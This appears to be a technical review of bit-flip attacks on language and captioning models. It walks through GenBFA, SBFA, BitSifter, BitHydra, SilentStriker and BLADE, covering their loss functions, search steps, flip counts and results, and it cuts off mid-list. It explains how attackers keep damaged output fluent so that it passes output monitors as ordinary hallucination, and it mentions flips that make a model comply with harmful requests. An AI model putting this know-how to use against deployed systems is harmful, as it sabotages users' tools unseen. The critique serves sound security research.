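NMT-Stroke gave a translation model a fluent sentence to copy. Most researchers who later attacked general-purpose language models with billions of parameters returned to the older aim of raising cross-entropy until accuracy collapses. A language model attacked this way usually produces unreadable text.

### Why raising the cross-entropy breaks the grammar

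An attacker who uses this loss takes a sample of ordinary text and looks for bit flips that make each next token less probable. Few of those tokens carry facts. In "The capital of Peru is Lima, a city on the coast", "Lima" names the capital, and most of the other words serve only grammar. The loss averages over all the tokens, so making "of", "is" and "a" improbable raises it far more than making "Lima" improbable.

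The loss can also rise more on predictable words, because it starts lower. For example, if the undamaged model gives "of" a probability of 0.95 and "coast" a probability of 0.05, their losses are 0.05 and 3.0. An attack that cuts both probabilities to one in a million raises both losses to 13.8, which is an increase of almost 13.8 for "of" but only 10.8 for "coast".

The lost probability has to go to other tokens, and the loss function doesn't specify which ones. Meta's downloadable Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and only a few of them fit any given place in a sentence.

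The model then has to continue from its own mistakes. If each token had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 50-token answer would have only a 0.5% chance of containing no errors. In practice, an error makes the next token even more likely to be wrong, because the model is then continuing a text, such as "The capital vor", that is unlike anything in its training data. Perplexity on a fixed text doesn't capture this, because the scoring program supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step.

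Bit flips can turn a model's text into gibberish even when the attacker isn't trying to raise the cross-entropy. In an early trial for *BitHydra*, an attack meant to make answers longer, flips scattered across a model often produced garbled symbols and broken tokens. In many cases, a few flips made the model's calculations fail with invalid numbers.

### AttentionBreaker: from thousands of flips to three

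Progressive Bit Search recomputes the gradients after every flip. Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *AttentionBreaker* that this takes too much time and memory on a large language model. Their method, first circulated in 2024, scores each weight by combining its gradient and its size, after scaling each to lie between 0 and 1. It then searches by running the model with different sets of flips.

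sensitivity = α · |gradient| + (1 − α) · |weight|

With α at 0.5, a weight with a scaled gradient of 0.2 and a scaled size of 0.9 scores 0.55, ahead of a weight with a gradient of 0.8 and a size of 0.1, which scores 0.45. A weight's size is presumably a rough sign of how much the network relies on it. Size doesn't affect how far a top-bit flip moves an INT8 weight.

The search then has three steps:

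1. In each layer, flip the top bit of a fixed share of the highest-scoring weights, measure the loss and restore the weights. Rank the layers by loss.
2. In the most sensitive layers, find the smallest share of weights that still pushes the loss above a chosen threshold. Keep the layer that needs the fewest weights.
3. Shrink that set with an evolutionary search called GenBFA.

In one example, the second step left a set of 5,872 weights, far too many for a practical attack. GenBFA randomly removes weights from this set to make a population of smaller sets, and scores each one.

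fitness = ± loss / number of weights in the set

The score is positive if the loss reaches the threshold and negative if it doesn't. With a threshold of 10, a set of 100 weights with a loss of 12 scores 0.12, a set of 10 weights with a loss of 11 scores 1.1, and a set of 5 weights with a loss of 8 scores −1.6. GenBFA carries the best set over unchanged, mixes it with other good sets, removes more weights at random and repeats until the score stops improving. Oddly, a higher loss makes the score worse below the threshold. This probably matters little, because the search starts with a set that reaches the threshold and never discards its best one.

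GenBFA reduced the number of flips from 5,872 to three. On an INT8 version of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, three flips lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model's perplexity on WikiText rose from 12.6 to 472,000, a factor of about 37,000. The published abstract of Das and colleagues gives the factor as 10^5.

The attacked model's perplexity of 472,000 is far worse than the roughly 128,000 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, so it must put most of its probability on wrong tokens. Xu and colleagues, who use GenBFA as a baseline for SilentStriker, describe the output after a GenBFA attack as gibberish that is easy to detect.

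### SBFA: one flip that keeps the weight in its normal range

In SBFA, Guo and colleagues reduced the attack to a single flip on most of the models they tested. They rank each weight by its gradient and by the furthest one flip can move it while keeping it within the layer's original range.

impact score = |gradient| × largest change within the range

The search keeps the 100 highest-scoring flips, tries each one on 100 questions and selects the one that lowers accuracy most. An allowed flip can move a weight by at most the width of its layer's range, so once a weight's gradient times that width falls below the hundredth-best score so far, the search can skip that weight and every weight in the layer with a smaller gradient. For Qwen3-14B, which has 14.8 billion parameters, the search had to score only 15,569 weights. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

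One flip lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights in BF16, from 68% to 0% on MMLU and from 89% to 0% on SST-2, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The search also found 52 different flips that could each push the MMLU score below what guessing would score. These are the best results of three runs, measured on only 100 questions, so they show what an attacker could achieve with luck, not in a typical attempt. When Guo and colleagues allowed flips only in INT8 weights, a single flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. Gemma 3 12B was the most resistant model. Five flips lowered its MMLU score to 4%, but seven flips lowered its SST-2 score only to 43%.

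GenBFA needs three flips on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and SBFA needs one, but the comparison isn't quite fair because GenBFA searched only the quantized weights, while SBFA could also use the small blocks that stay in a 16-bit format. Guo and colleagues' own adaptation of Progressive Bit Search, which could use those blocks, also reached 0% accuracy in three flips.

#### What the range limit hides

The range limit helps the attacker because a model with an extreme weight may crash. On a 32-bit version of Qwen-1.8B, the adapted Progressive Bit Search stopped with a numerical error after four flips, when SST-2 accuracy was still 73%. With the range limit, the search lowered accuracy to 1% after 13 flips. The limit also defeats a check that looks for weights outside their layer's usual range.

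But the limit applies only to the stored weight, and the damage also depends on the value the network multiplies it by. Suppose a flip changes a weight from 0.5 to −0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. The new weight passes a range check whatever the incoming value is. If that value is 2, the product changes by 2, but if it is 1,000, the product changes by 1,000, which can outweigh everything else in the sum.

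Some language models contain a few internal values much larger than the rest. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* suggests that differences in these outliers may partly explain why some models are more fragile than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues found many of the damaging flips in one block of weights in layer 1. When they excluded that block, they still found 18 damaging flips, mostly in the corresponding block of layer 0.

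#### What a score of zero means

Guo and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a readable answer in the wrong form would also score zero. They report neither perplexities nor sample outputs. However, a model that answered "positive" for every film review in SST-2 would get about half of them right, so a score of 0% means the attacked model had almost certainly stopped giving either label. This fits the corrupted output that *TFL* describes.

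Flips found with MMLU questions also damaged performance on other tests. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, both models tested fell to 0%. On ARC-Easy, which contains multiple-choice science questions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79% to 32% and Qwen3-8B from 83% to 41%. The ARC-Easy scores stayed above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, probably because the usual program for that test compares the probabilities of the listed answers and doesn't need the model to write anything, although the paper describes exact matching for every test. If the paper used that program, the damaged models could still pick out some correct answers even though they could no longer write them.

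### BitSifter: some readable false answers, but a doubtful headline

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim that a single flip can cause more specific failures than wrecked text, such as factual errors, poor reasoning or harmful content. They searched models stored as GGUF files, a format often used to run models on personal computers. Their search tool, BitSifter, measures how much a flip changes the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over a set of prompts. It then picks five bits for each of the three kinds of failure.

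According to the abstract, one flip cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%, but the paper's results don't support this for a flipped weight. They show zero accuracy only for flips in the file's header and metadata, which describe how to load the model, and those flips stopped the model from running. For flips in the weights, average accuracy was between 18% and 38%, depending on the part of the network. Average accuracy was 5% for the five bits chosen for harmful content, compared with 57% for randomly chosen bits.

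These averages may not describe single flips, because the setup mentions "500-bit flip units". The breakdown by part of the network is also unreliable. The text assigns one of the table's feed-forward figures to the output layer, so some rows may be mixed up. In the table, feed-forward layers have the lowest accuracy and, strangely, the lowest perplexity, which would otherwise suggest fluent corruption.

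Some of the damaged model's sample answers are fluent but false. When asked who wrote the Harry Potter books, it named "British writer Catharina Evelyn Harry", born in 1937, and its output described her as also a screenwriter and director who had died in 2003. This answer is as fluent as any that an attack designed to preserve fluency could produce. Other samples fail visibly. A question about quantum mechanics got an empty reply, and an answer about the world's oceans repeatedly listed the Atlantic, the Pacific, the Indian and a nonexistent "Western Ocean".

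The harmful example is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the printed example, the user asked the model to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated, whereas the abstract describes calls for human extermination in response to ordinary queries. The undamaged model's output avoided the question.

Single flips can apparently leave some false answers readable, though BitSifter doesn't select for readability when it searches for flips that cause factual errors. In that search, it ranks flips by the change in the model's probabilities multiplied by the damaged model's uncertainty. Neither quantity favors grammatical text, and higher uncertainty probably makes the text worse. It is also uncertain whether the flip caused any particular false answer. Yan and colleagues ran their hardware attack on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the printed answers from before the attack also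 contain mistakes, such as a claim that people wear coats in summer. Asking the original and damaged models the same questions many times would show how many of the errors came from the flip.

### Comparing single flips across models

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips* (2026) studies the effects of single flips more systematically. The researchers used five existing search methods to pick 64 bits in each of three language models. They flipped one bit at a time in INT8 copies of the weights and restored it before trying the next. They measured perplexity on WikiText and the relative accuracy drop on 1,140 MMLU questions. They also recorded the most probable first token of each answer to see whether the model gave the same response to different questions.

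Two of the methods are AttentionBreaker's ranking and Progressive Bit Search. The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that had each effect.

| Bits chosen by | Model | Perplexity of 1,000 or more | Accuracy cut by at least half | Same first token on over half the questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttentionBreaker | Llama-2-7B | 61 | 1 | 53 |
| AttentionBreaker | Mistral-7B | 48 | 62 | 32 |
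| AttentionBreaker | Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progressive Bit Search | Llama-2-7B | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Progressive Bit Search | Mistral-7B | 6 | 44 | 13 |
| Progressive Bit Search | Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 3 | 5 |

In the top row, nearly every flip raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 8.4 to over 1,000, but only one cut its accuracy by half. This is probably because of how the loss is scored. The undamaged model scored 47.1%, so falling to 25%, the score expected from guessing, is a 47% loss, just short of the 50% cutoff. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so falling to 25% is a 61% loss, which meets the cutoff.

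The accuracy score must also have ignored every token except the letters A to D. For 60 of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips, Llama-2-7B's most probable first token was not one of these letters on at least 90% of the questions. If those answers had counted as wrong, accuracy could not have been above 10%. Someone who read only the accuracy column would conclude that Llama-2-7B still worked fairly well, when it had mostly stopped answering.

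The researchers conclude that accuracy loss alone doesn't describe the damage. After at least 14 of the Progressive Bit Search flips in Llama-2-7B, the model gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half the questions, yet accuracy fell by less than a tenth. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 flips cut accuracy by half or more without any one token dominating the answers. Perplexity also doesn't reflect some of the damage. Of the 64 flips in the same Mistral-7B test, 44 cut accuracy by at least half and 27 left perplexity below 100, so at least seven did both.

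The most common repeated tokens included line breaks and blanks, which suggest a broken or empty reply. But the study covers only the first token, and a line break could come before a readable answer, so these patterns don't show how often the text is gibberish.

#### The same flips in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, and developers often build one by training an existing language model further. The researchers tested nine such models, three built on each of the three language models. They flipped bits at the positions already found in the language models without searching again, as an attacker might after studying only the public language model.

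Each of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips cut accuracy by at least half in all three models built on Llama-2-7B, but only one did so in the original. Further training may have made these models more fragile, but the type of question is probably a large part of the reason. The three models had to write a word or phrase, so they didn't have a 25% chance of guessing the right letter. The most common first tokens included line breaks, the end-of-text marker and the word "The". An answer that begins with "The" doesn't follow the instruction to reply with a single word or phrase, but it may still be good English.

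### BitHydra: answers that don't stop

*BitHydra* (2026) causes a different visible failure, in which answers run on far too long. It changes only the weights that score the token marking the end of an answer, so the model rarely produces that token. In ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, one to four flips made 90% to 100% of answers run to the limit of 2,048 tokens. Before the attack, most of these models averaged 200 to 400 tokens per answer. For a given preceding text, the flips don't change the relative odds of any two other tokens, so the sentences stay mostly grammatical. In Llama-3-8B, the rate of grammar errors rose from almost zero to 2 per 100 words, and a standard readability score fell from 50.6 to 41.6. But the model keeps writing after the answer is complete, and it often repeats itself. In one example, the attacked model correctly answers that the capital of France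 is Paris, then goes on to describe the city's landmarks, its culture and the organizations based there. A user might find the first paragraph helpful, but would surely notice that the answer keeps going.

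## September 2025: suppressing the key words of correct answers

By 2025, one to three bit flips could reduce a large language model's accuracy to zero, but anyone who read the output would see something was wrong. SilentStriker is an attack designed to destroy accuracy while keeping the text readable. Xu and colleagues released it in September 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

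### Why the two goals conflict

Earlier attacks raise the cross-entropy, and low perplexity is the usual sign of fluent text. An attacker cannot raise cross-entropy and lower perplexity on the same text, because perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. In the slides for their conference talk, Xu and colleagues call getting around this conflict the core challenge.

NMT-Stroke avoided it by lowering the cross-entropy of a sentence the attacker had chosen, but this makes the model give the same output for nearly every input. Xu and colleagues wanted a different wrong answer to each question, so they had no fixed text to aim for.

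Xu and colleagues considered measuring how far the new answer is from the old one in meaning. A second model can estimate this by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. But the search needs gradients, which exist only if a tiny change in a weight makes a tiny change in the loss. The attacked model would have to pick actual words before the second model could read them, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every word the same and occasionally swaps one for another, so there is no useful gradient. The probabilities of individual tokens do change smoothly, so they built their loss from those.

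### Penalizing the words that carry the answer

The attack starts with a few simple questions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The undamaged model answers them, and a program labels each word of the answers with its part of speech. The researchers discard adverbs, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, articles, interjections and punctuation. The remaining words are the key words, and the tokens that spell them are the key tokens.

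One question in the paper asks for the tallest mountain in the world. The undamaged model's answer begins "Mount Everest, located in the Himalayas on the border between Nepal and Tibet". Its key words are "Mount", "Everest", "located", "Himalayas", "border", "Nepal" and "Tibet".

The first part of the loss adds up the probabilities of all the key tokens at every position in the answer, then squares the total.

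key-word loss = (Σ over positions Σ over key tokens p)²

The sum before squaring is roughly the expected number of key tokens in the answer. If each of the seven words is a single token, with a probability of 0.9 in its own place and almost zero elsewhere, the sum is 6.3 and the loss is 39.7. If some flips then cut the probability of "Everest" to 0.1, the sum falls to 5.5 and the loss to 30.3.

Cutting "border" to 0.1 would lower the loss by the same amount, although the answer would still be right. The loss treats all seven words alike, so it makes the answer wrong only by suppressing every specific word in it. One advantage of counting every position is that the model can't lower the loss by moving "Everest" elsewhere in the sentence.

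A given cut in probability changes the squared sum more when the sum is large, so Xu and colleagues chose squaring to get stronger gradients while the key words are still probable.

This loss also differs from cross-entropy in that it barely changes when an already unlikely key word becomes even less likely. Cutting a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million changes the sum of key-token probabilities by less than 0.001, so the attack gains almost nothing from suppressing that word further. The same cut adds 6.9 to the token's cross-entropy, so an attack that raises cross-entropy always gains from doing more damage.

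### Which text has to stay predictable

The second part of the loss is a perplexity, and the search tries to keep it low.

total loss = key-word loss + exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(yᵢ))

Here the y's are the N tokens of some text, but Xu and colleagues never say which text. Their slides write the tokens as x, the letter the paper uses for the question, though this is probably just the textbook formula for perplexity. The paper also doesn't specify which preceding words the model is given when it computes the key-token probabilities.

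If the text is the undamaged model's answer, the two parts of the loss still conflict, because that answer contains the key words. In the example, the answer has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and seven of them are key tokens. To see how much the two parts conflict, suppose that the other seven tokens each keep a probability of 0.9 whatever the attack does to the key tokens.

| Probability of each key token | Key-word loss | Perplexity | Total |
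| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 39.7 | 1.1 | 40.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Suppressing the key words lowers the total at first, because the key-word loss falls much faster than the perplexity rises. The total is lowest at a value near 0.12. Below that, further suppression raises the total, because the key-word loss is already almost zero and the perplexity keeps growing. Damage to "in", "the" or "between" always raises the total, since it raises the perplexity and leaves the key-word loss unchanged. The loss could therefore favor fluent corruption even if suppressing the key words improves one part of it and worsens the other.

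The balance depends on the answer's length because Xu and colleagues add the two parts without weighting them. In an answer ten times as long, with 70 key tokens among 140, the key-word loss starts at almost 4,000 instead of 40, and the best value for each key token falls to about 0.02.

The y's could instead be the damaged model's own output. Then there is no direct conflict, because a wrong answer such as "Mauna Kea" can have a low perplexity and contain no key words. But a model can also easily get a low perplexity on its own output in undesirable ways, such as by writing "of of of" and assigning each word a high probability.

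A third possibility is unrelated ordinary text. That would weaken the conflict but not remove it, because a flip that makes the model worse at naming places would also make it worse at predicting a Wikipedia article about Nepal.

### The search, and why it needs two rounds

The search is a variant of Progressive Bit Search. It covers the large blocks of weights in each layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward network. In each block, it picks the ten weights with the largest gradients, flips one bit in each, measures the loss and restores the weights. It then keeps the ten flips from the block where the loss was lowest, recomputes the gradients and repeats the process.

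In INT8, the search always flips the top bit. The researchers also attacked models in FP4, a format that gives each weight one of 16 values. Flipping the top bit of an FP4 weight only changes its sign, which does nothing to a zero and little to a small number. On an FP4 copy of Llama 3.1 8B, 500 top-bit flips had no noticeable effect. When the search instead chose whichever bit changed each weight most, for example turning a stored 0 into an 8, 40 flips lowered the model's accuracy sharply.

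In the INT8 copy of the same model, accuracy fell sharply after two rounds of ten flips. A single round of 20 or 50 flips did not have this effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that the rounds matter but don't explain why.

Part of the reason is probably that gradients predict the effect of a large jump poorly. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues describe bit flips as "discrete and highly non-smooth", and their search applies one flip at a time, starting again from the altered model after each. After ten large jumps, the gradients of the undamaged model may be a poor guide to which weight to change next.

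But a single round also has to put all its flips into one block, whereas two rounds can damage two, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fresh gradients from the effect of damaging a second block. Picking ten flips in each of two blocks from the original gradients would show whether fresh gradients are necessary.

### Results with 50 flips

Xu and colleagues tested five downloadable models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 50 bit flips in INT8 and 100 in FP4. They measured accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems, TriviaQA's general knowledge questions, and DROP's questions about a passage, many of which require counting or arithmetic. Answers to GSM8K and TriviaQA had to match the reference exactly, while DROP gave partial credit for overlapping words. GPT-4o rated how natural the answers sounded, from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers also ran GenBFA and PrisonBreak,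 which flips bits to make a model comply with harmful requests.

The table shows the results for the INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | Before attack | PrisonBreak | GenBFA | SilentStriker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP accuracy | 49.3% | 45.6% | 0% | 5.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 65.7% | 60.1% | 0% | 7.6% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 74.8% | 66.7% | 0% | 12.6% |
| DROP naturalness | 88.3 | 84.5 | 0 | 68.2 |
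| GSM8K naturalness | 66.0 | 61.1 | 0 | 63.0 |
| TriviaQA naturalness | 73.7 | 68.4 | 0 | 67.3 |
| WikiText perplexity | 19.5 | 33.1 | 550,000 | 60.4 |

SilentStriker removes most of the accuracy without producing the gibberish that GenBFA does. The paper's introduction reports that GSM8K naturalness fell to 61.1, but the results table lists that score for PrisonBreak.

The loss of accuracy is consistent across models. Of the 15 INT8 accuracy scores after the attack, 12 are below 10% and the highest is 12.6%. Fifty flips may be more than necessary, since the accuracy of the INT8 Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K dropped sharply at 20 flips and changed little from 20 to 60.

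Two questions were enough to guide the search. Accuracy fell much less with only one question, and using 5, 10 or 20 made little further difference. These results are averages over three sets of generated questions.

This is surprising because the key words of two simple answers rarely appear in the test questions. An attack that only made "Himalayas" and "Nepal" improbable would not affect the model's answer to a mathematics problem about the price of apples. The flips must damage something more general that the model needs to get specific content right. Xu and colleagues don't investigate what that is, so the key-word loss explains how they chose the flips but not why the model fails on other tasks.

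Guo and colleagues include SilentStriker in a comparison in *TFL*, but this is not an independent confirmation. The accuracies they report for it match the published ones after rounding, except that the INT8 and FP4 figures are swapped for two of the three models. They also list 50 flips for FP4, where Xu and colleagues used 100.

### Removing half of the loss

Xu and colleagues ran the attack without each part of the loss in turn to see what that part contributes. They again flipped 50 bits in the INT8 Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on GSM8K.

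| Loss used in the search | Accuracy | Naturalness | WikiText perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Both parts | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Key words only | 0.0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| Perplexity only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |

The key-word loss alone produces gibberish. It doesn't penalize words such as "the" and "between", but flips that suppress content words can easily disturb the grammar too, and nothing in the loss prevents this. The attack therefore needs the perplexity term, and this is the paper's best evidence that an attacker can choose bit flips that keep the output readable.

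Fifty of the largest possible changes to INT8 weights lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points when the attack used the perplexity term by itself. The number of flips alone is therefore a poor predictor of the damage.

These flips lowered the WikiText perplexity by more than a quarter, so the model predicted Wikipedia articles better than it had before the attack. The unspecified text in the perplexity term might resemble WikiText, or flips chosen to make short answers more predictable might also help the model predict longer prose. Neither accuracy nor naturalness improved, so WikiText perplexity is a poor measure of the quality of answers.

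Xu and colleagues argue that the attack should leave function words out of the suppressed set, since suppressing them would break the sentences. That is plausible, but they don't report a trial that suppresses function words too. The perplexity term might protect the grammar well enough by itself.

### How natural the answers are

The published abstract claims that the attacks succeed "without compromising the naturalness of generated text". The main evidence for this is the naturalness score, which is hard to interpret because of the instructions given to the judge.

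The prompt tells GPT-4o to be tolerant and as generous as possible, and to ignore whether the text is true, logical or coherent. Ignoring truth is reasonable, because the accuracy tests already measure it. One of the prompt's examples, which says that Apple invented quantum computers, gets 90 points, the same as a correct sentence about them. Ignoring coherence is harder to justify, since a reader would notice an incoherent reply. The prompt also doesn't include the question, so GPT-4o apparently can't tell whether the text answers it.

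A score from 60 to 80 can mean a small problem or a very large one, because the range covers both text with clear errors or awkward phrasing and meaningless text in which some of the words could belong to a sentence. The prompt gives 60 points to "49 field goos to be the one that got the 21."

The best-known result, a fall from 66.0 to 63.0 on GSM8K, is very weak evidence because the undamaged answers were already only six points above that example. In the INT8 results for GSM8K, the other four models started much higher and fell further.

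| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Naturalness, before and after | WikiText perplexity, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3%, 12.3% | 78.1, 60.5 | 24.7, 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7%, 7.6% | 66.0, 63.0 | 19.5, 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0%, 8.7% | 83.4, 66.8 | 23.9, 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2%, 0.0% | 91.2, 60.8 | 28.1, 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7%, 9.1% | 83.8, 61.2 | 11.0, 65.7 |

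The models all ended between 60 and 67, regardless of their starting scores. Across all three sets of questions, the average fall in INT8 was about 20 points, and the three-point fall was the smallest of the 15. Ten of the 15 scores were above 80 before the attack, and none were afterwards. These scores are averages, so they could also come from a mixture of good sentences and very bad ones.

Xu and colleagues support their case with both the naturalness score and perplexity, but WikiText perplexity doesn't test the damaged model's own sentences. A rise from 19.5 to 60.4 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to about a third of its former value. The researchers call this rise moderate, which is fair compared with GenBFA, but it is large for a model whose perplexity differs by only 1.2 between INT8 and FP4.

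### What the damaged model writes

The paper prints 13 answers from the INT8 Llama 3.1 8B after the attack. Nearly all are made of recognizable English sentences, and all are far more readable than GenBFA's output for the same prompts. However, only three give a definite wrong answer.

The model names Thomas Jefferson as the first president of the United States and describes a CPU as a device for listening to music. It also gives Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the tallest mountain in the world. This is a less clear success for the attack, because Mauna Kea is taller than Everest when measured from its base on the sea floor, and some readers would accept the answer as correct.

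The other ten mostly miss the point of the question. Asked for the number of players in a soccer team, the model writes that the match starts at 18:00 and is a beautiful moment. Asked for the boiling point of water, it hopes for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C". A request to translate a sentence into French produces this:

> I am 73 years old, and I have always wanted to fly to France

The sentence is natural and would probably score above 90 by itself. But the person who asked for the translation would immediately know that something had gone wrong, even without knowing French. The damaged model is much better at writing ordinary sentences than plausible replies.

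In several answers, the model also describes what the user asked about without naming it. For example, the musical instrument with 88 keys "is a symbol of the Church", the chemical symbol for water is one that many people have used, and the poem about the seasons is a beautiful work by a man of God. Counting repeated first tokens, as *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* does, might detect this pattern, but Xu and colleagues report no similar count.

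The samples are also short, and many stop mid-sentence, as do some from the undamaged model. They don't show whether the text stays readable over several paragraphs, where errors have more time to build up.

### Passing for ordinary hallucination

Xu and colleagues argue that people will mistake the damage for hallucination, the tendency of undamaged language models to state made-up things as fact. In their view, checking billions of weights for tampering is too demanding for small devices, so defenders watch the output instead. This catches gibberish, but fluent errors look like the mistakes users already expect.

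This argument is convincing for the Jefferson answer. The undamaged Llama 3.1 8B gets a quarter of the TriviaQA questions wrong, so nobody could infer an attack from one false name. The argument is weaker for the French translation and the soccer match, because an undamaged model that hallucinates usually still attempts the task, and these replies don't. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether users or automatic monitors could tell the attacked model from an undamaged one, so their claim about detection is based on the judge's scores and the samples. The claim also concerns single answers, and a model that is wrong nine times out of ten is much easier to detect over a series of questions.

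### Who could use the attack, and on which models

Xu and colleagues consider a white-box attacker who targets models on phones and similar devices, which often lack error-correcting memory.

*Invisible Hands*, released two months later, lists SilentStriker among the attacks that need the victim's weights, gradients and data. Two generated questions are enough data, but the gradients take far more resources. *Invisible Hands* estimates that computing them for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 68 GB of memory, and Xu and colleagues used five graphics processors with 80 GB each.

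*Invisible Hands* selects weights to attack without using gradients. It finds the layer that most changes the spread of the model's internal values, then ranks each weight in that layer by its size times the size of the values it multiplies. The attacker does this on a public model with the same design as the victim's. According to the paper, the vulnerable positions stay the same even if the victim has trained the model further on private data. The paper's stated goals are to reduce accuracy and to force a chosen wrong class, with no term for keeping text readable. The method loosens the white-box requirement for attacks that destroy accuracy, but nobody has shown that it works for attacks that keep the output fluent.

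The one limitation Xu and colleagues state is that they tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A computer short of memory may load and unload experts as needed. An attacker would then have trouble finding a particular weight, and the damage might vanish the next time the computer loaded a fresh copy of that expert.

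Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, got around part of this problem by attacking the router instead of the experts. The router is much smaller, and the model uses it for every token. They found that a few experts are unusually active when a model is about to end its answer, and they flipped router bits to keep tokens away from those experts. Like *BitHydra*, the attack makes answers run on too long. It shows that bit flips can control the behavior of mixture-of-experts models, but it is designed to leave the content of the answers largely intact, so it doesn't show whether suppressing key words would work on these models.

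## December 2025: changing the meaning of image captions

In December 2025, three months after SilentStriker, Haider and colleagues released BLADE, an attack on image captioners. It searches for bit flips that make the captioner produce a well-formed but false caption, such as "a man sitting on a bench" for a photograph of two people. Unlike SilentStriker, which includes fluency in the loss that guides its search, BLADE chooses candidate flips with ordinary cross-entropy and then scores the resulting captions for meaning and fluency.

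### The objective

BLADE scores each new caption c and tries to make the score J as high as possible.

J(c) = d(y, c) − λ · ln PPL(c)

Here y is the dataset's reference caption for the picture, and d estimates how far the new caption's meaning is from it. PPL is the new caption's perplexity under DistilGPT2, the undamaged outside model, and λ sets how much fluency counts.

BLADE computes the distance from sentence embeddings produced by a model called SBERT. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence, and training pushes sentences with similar meanings toward similar lists. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) describes a standard method in which each list is a vector of length 1, and two sentences count as a match if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is above a threshold. The cosine is 1 for vectors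 that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. BLADE uses 1 minus the cosine as the distance. If embeddings had only two numbers instead of hundreds, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and a distance of 0.04.

Suppose the undamaged caption has a distance of 0.30 and a perplexity of 50. With λ at 0.005, the value in the main experiments, J is 0.30 − 0.005 · 3.91, or about 0.28. A new caption with a distance of 0.45 and a perplexity of 300 has a J of about 0.42, so BLADE ranks it higher.

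### What embedding distance misses

In one of the paper's examples, the undamaged captioner writes "two people sitting on a bench" and the attacked one writes "a man sitting on a bench". The attacked caption gets the number of people wrong, but the two captions share four of the seven different words they contain between them. A harmless rewording such as "there is a bench with a couple seated on it" shares only three of twelve with the original. If the embedding responds mainly to wording, the accurate rewording will change it more than the error does.

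Embeddings often do respond this way. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) used a language model to replace the correct fact in each answer with a plausible wrong one, changing nothing else in the sentence. A widely used sentence encoder gave the correct and incorrect answers an average cosine of 0.91, a distance of only 0.09. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

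*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) contains the closest test to BLADE's use of embeddings. It examines a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The program raises an alarm at a distance of 0.4, the same threshold BLADE uses for whether a caption has drifted far enough. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning. The largest distance among those edits was 0.168, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" produced a distance of 0.039. Changes of quantity, like the one from two people to one man, were among the edits the program handled worst.

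Frias also compared reversed statements with faithful rewordings. The reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 comparisons, but the rewordings had replaced far more words. When the amount of shared wording was the same, the two best encoder setups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in similarity to the original 79% to 90% of the time, so embeddings do carry some information about meaning. The test sets were small and the texts were not captions, but the results are still a good reason to doubt that a distance of 0.4 means a caption is false, or that a smaller distance means it is true.

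A better embedding might help, but *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports related problems even in a model trained to be sensitive to facts. Shared names can outweigh an error in how the named things are related, and leaving out a fact lowers the similarity even if the rest is true.

A further difficulty is that BLADE measures distance from the reference caption, not from the undamaged model's caption. A person might describe a photograph as "a dog waits by the road", and a captioning model might write "two people sitting on a bench". Both can be true, but their embeddings will be far apart. Haider and colleagues say BLADE sometimes failed to change a caption because the original was already misleading enough to meet the objective. Some of those original captions may only have described a different part of the picture.

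### Fluency by accepting or rejecting flips

The search works on one picture at a time, in a captioner with INT8 weights:

1. Caption the picture with the current model and compute the gradients of that caption's cross-entropy.
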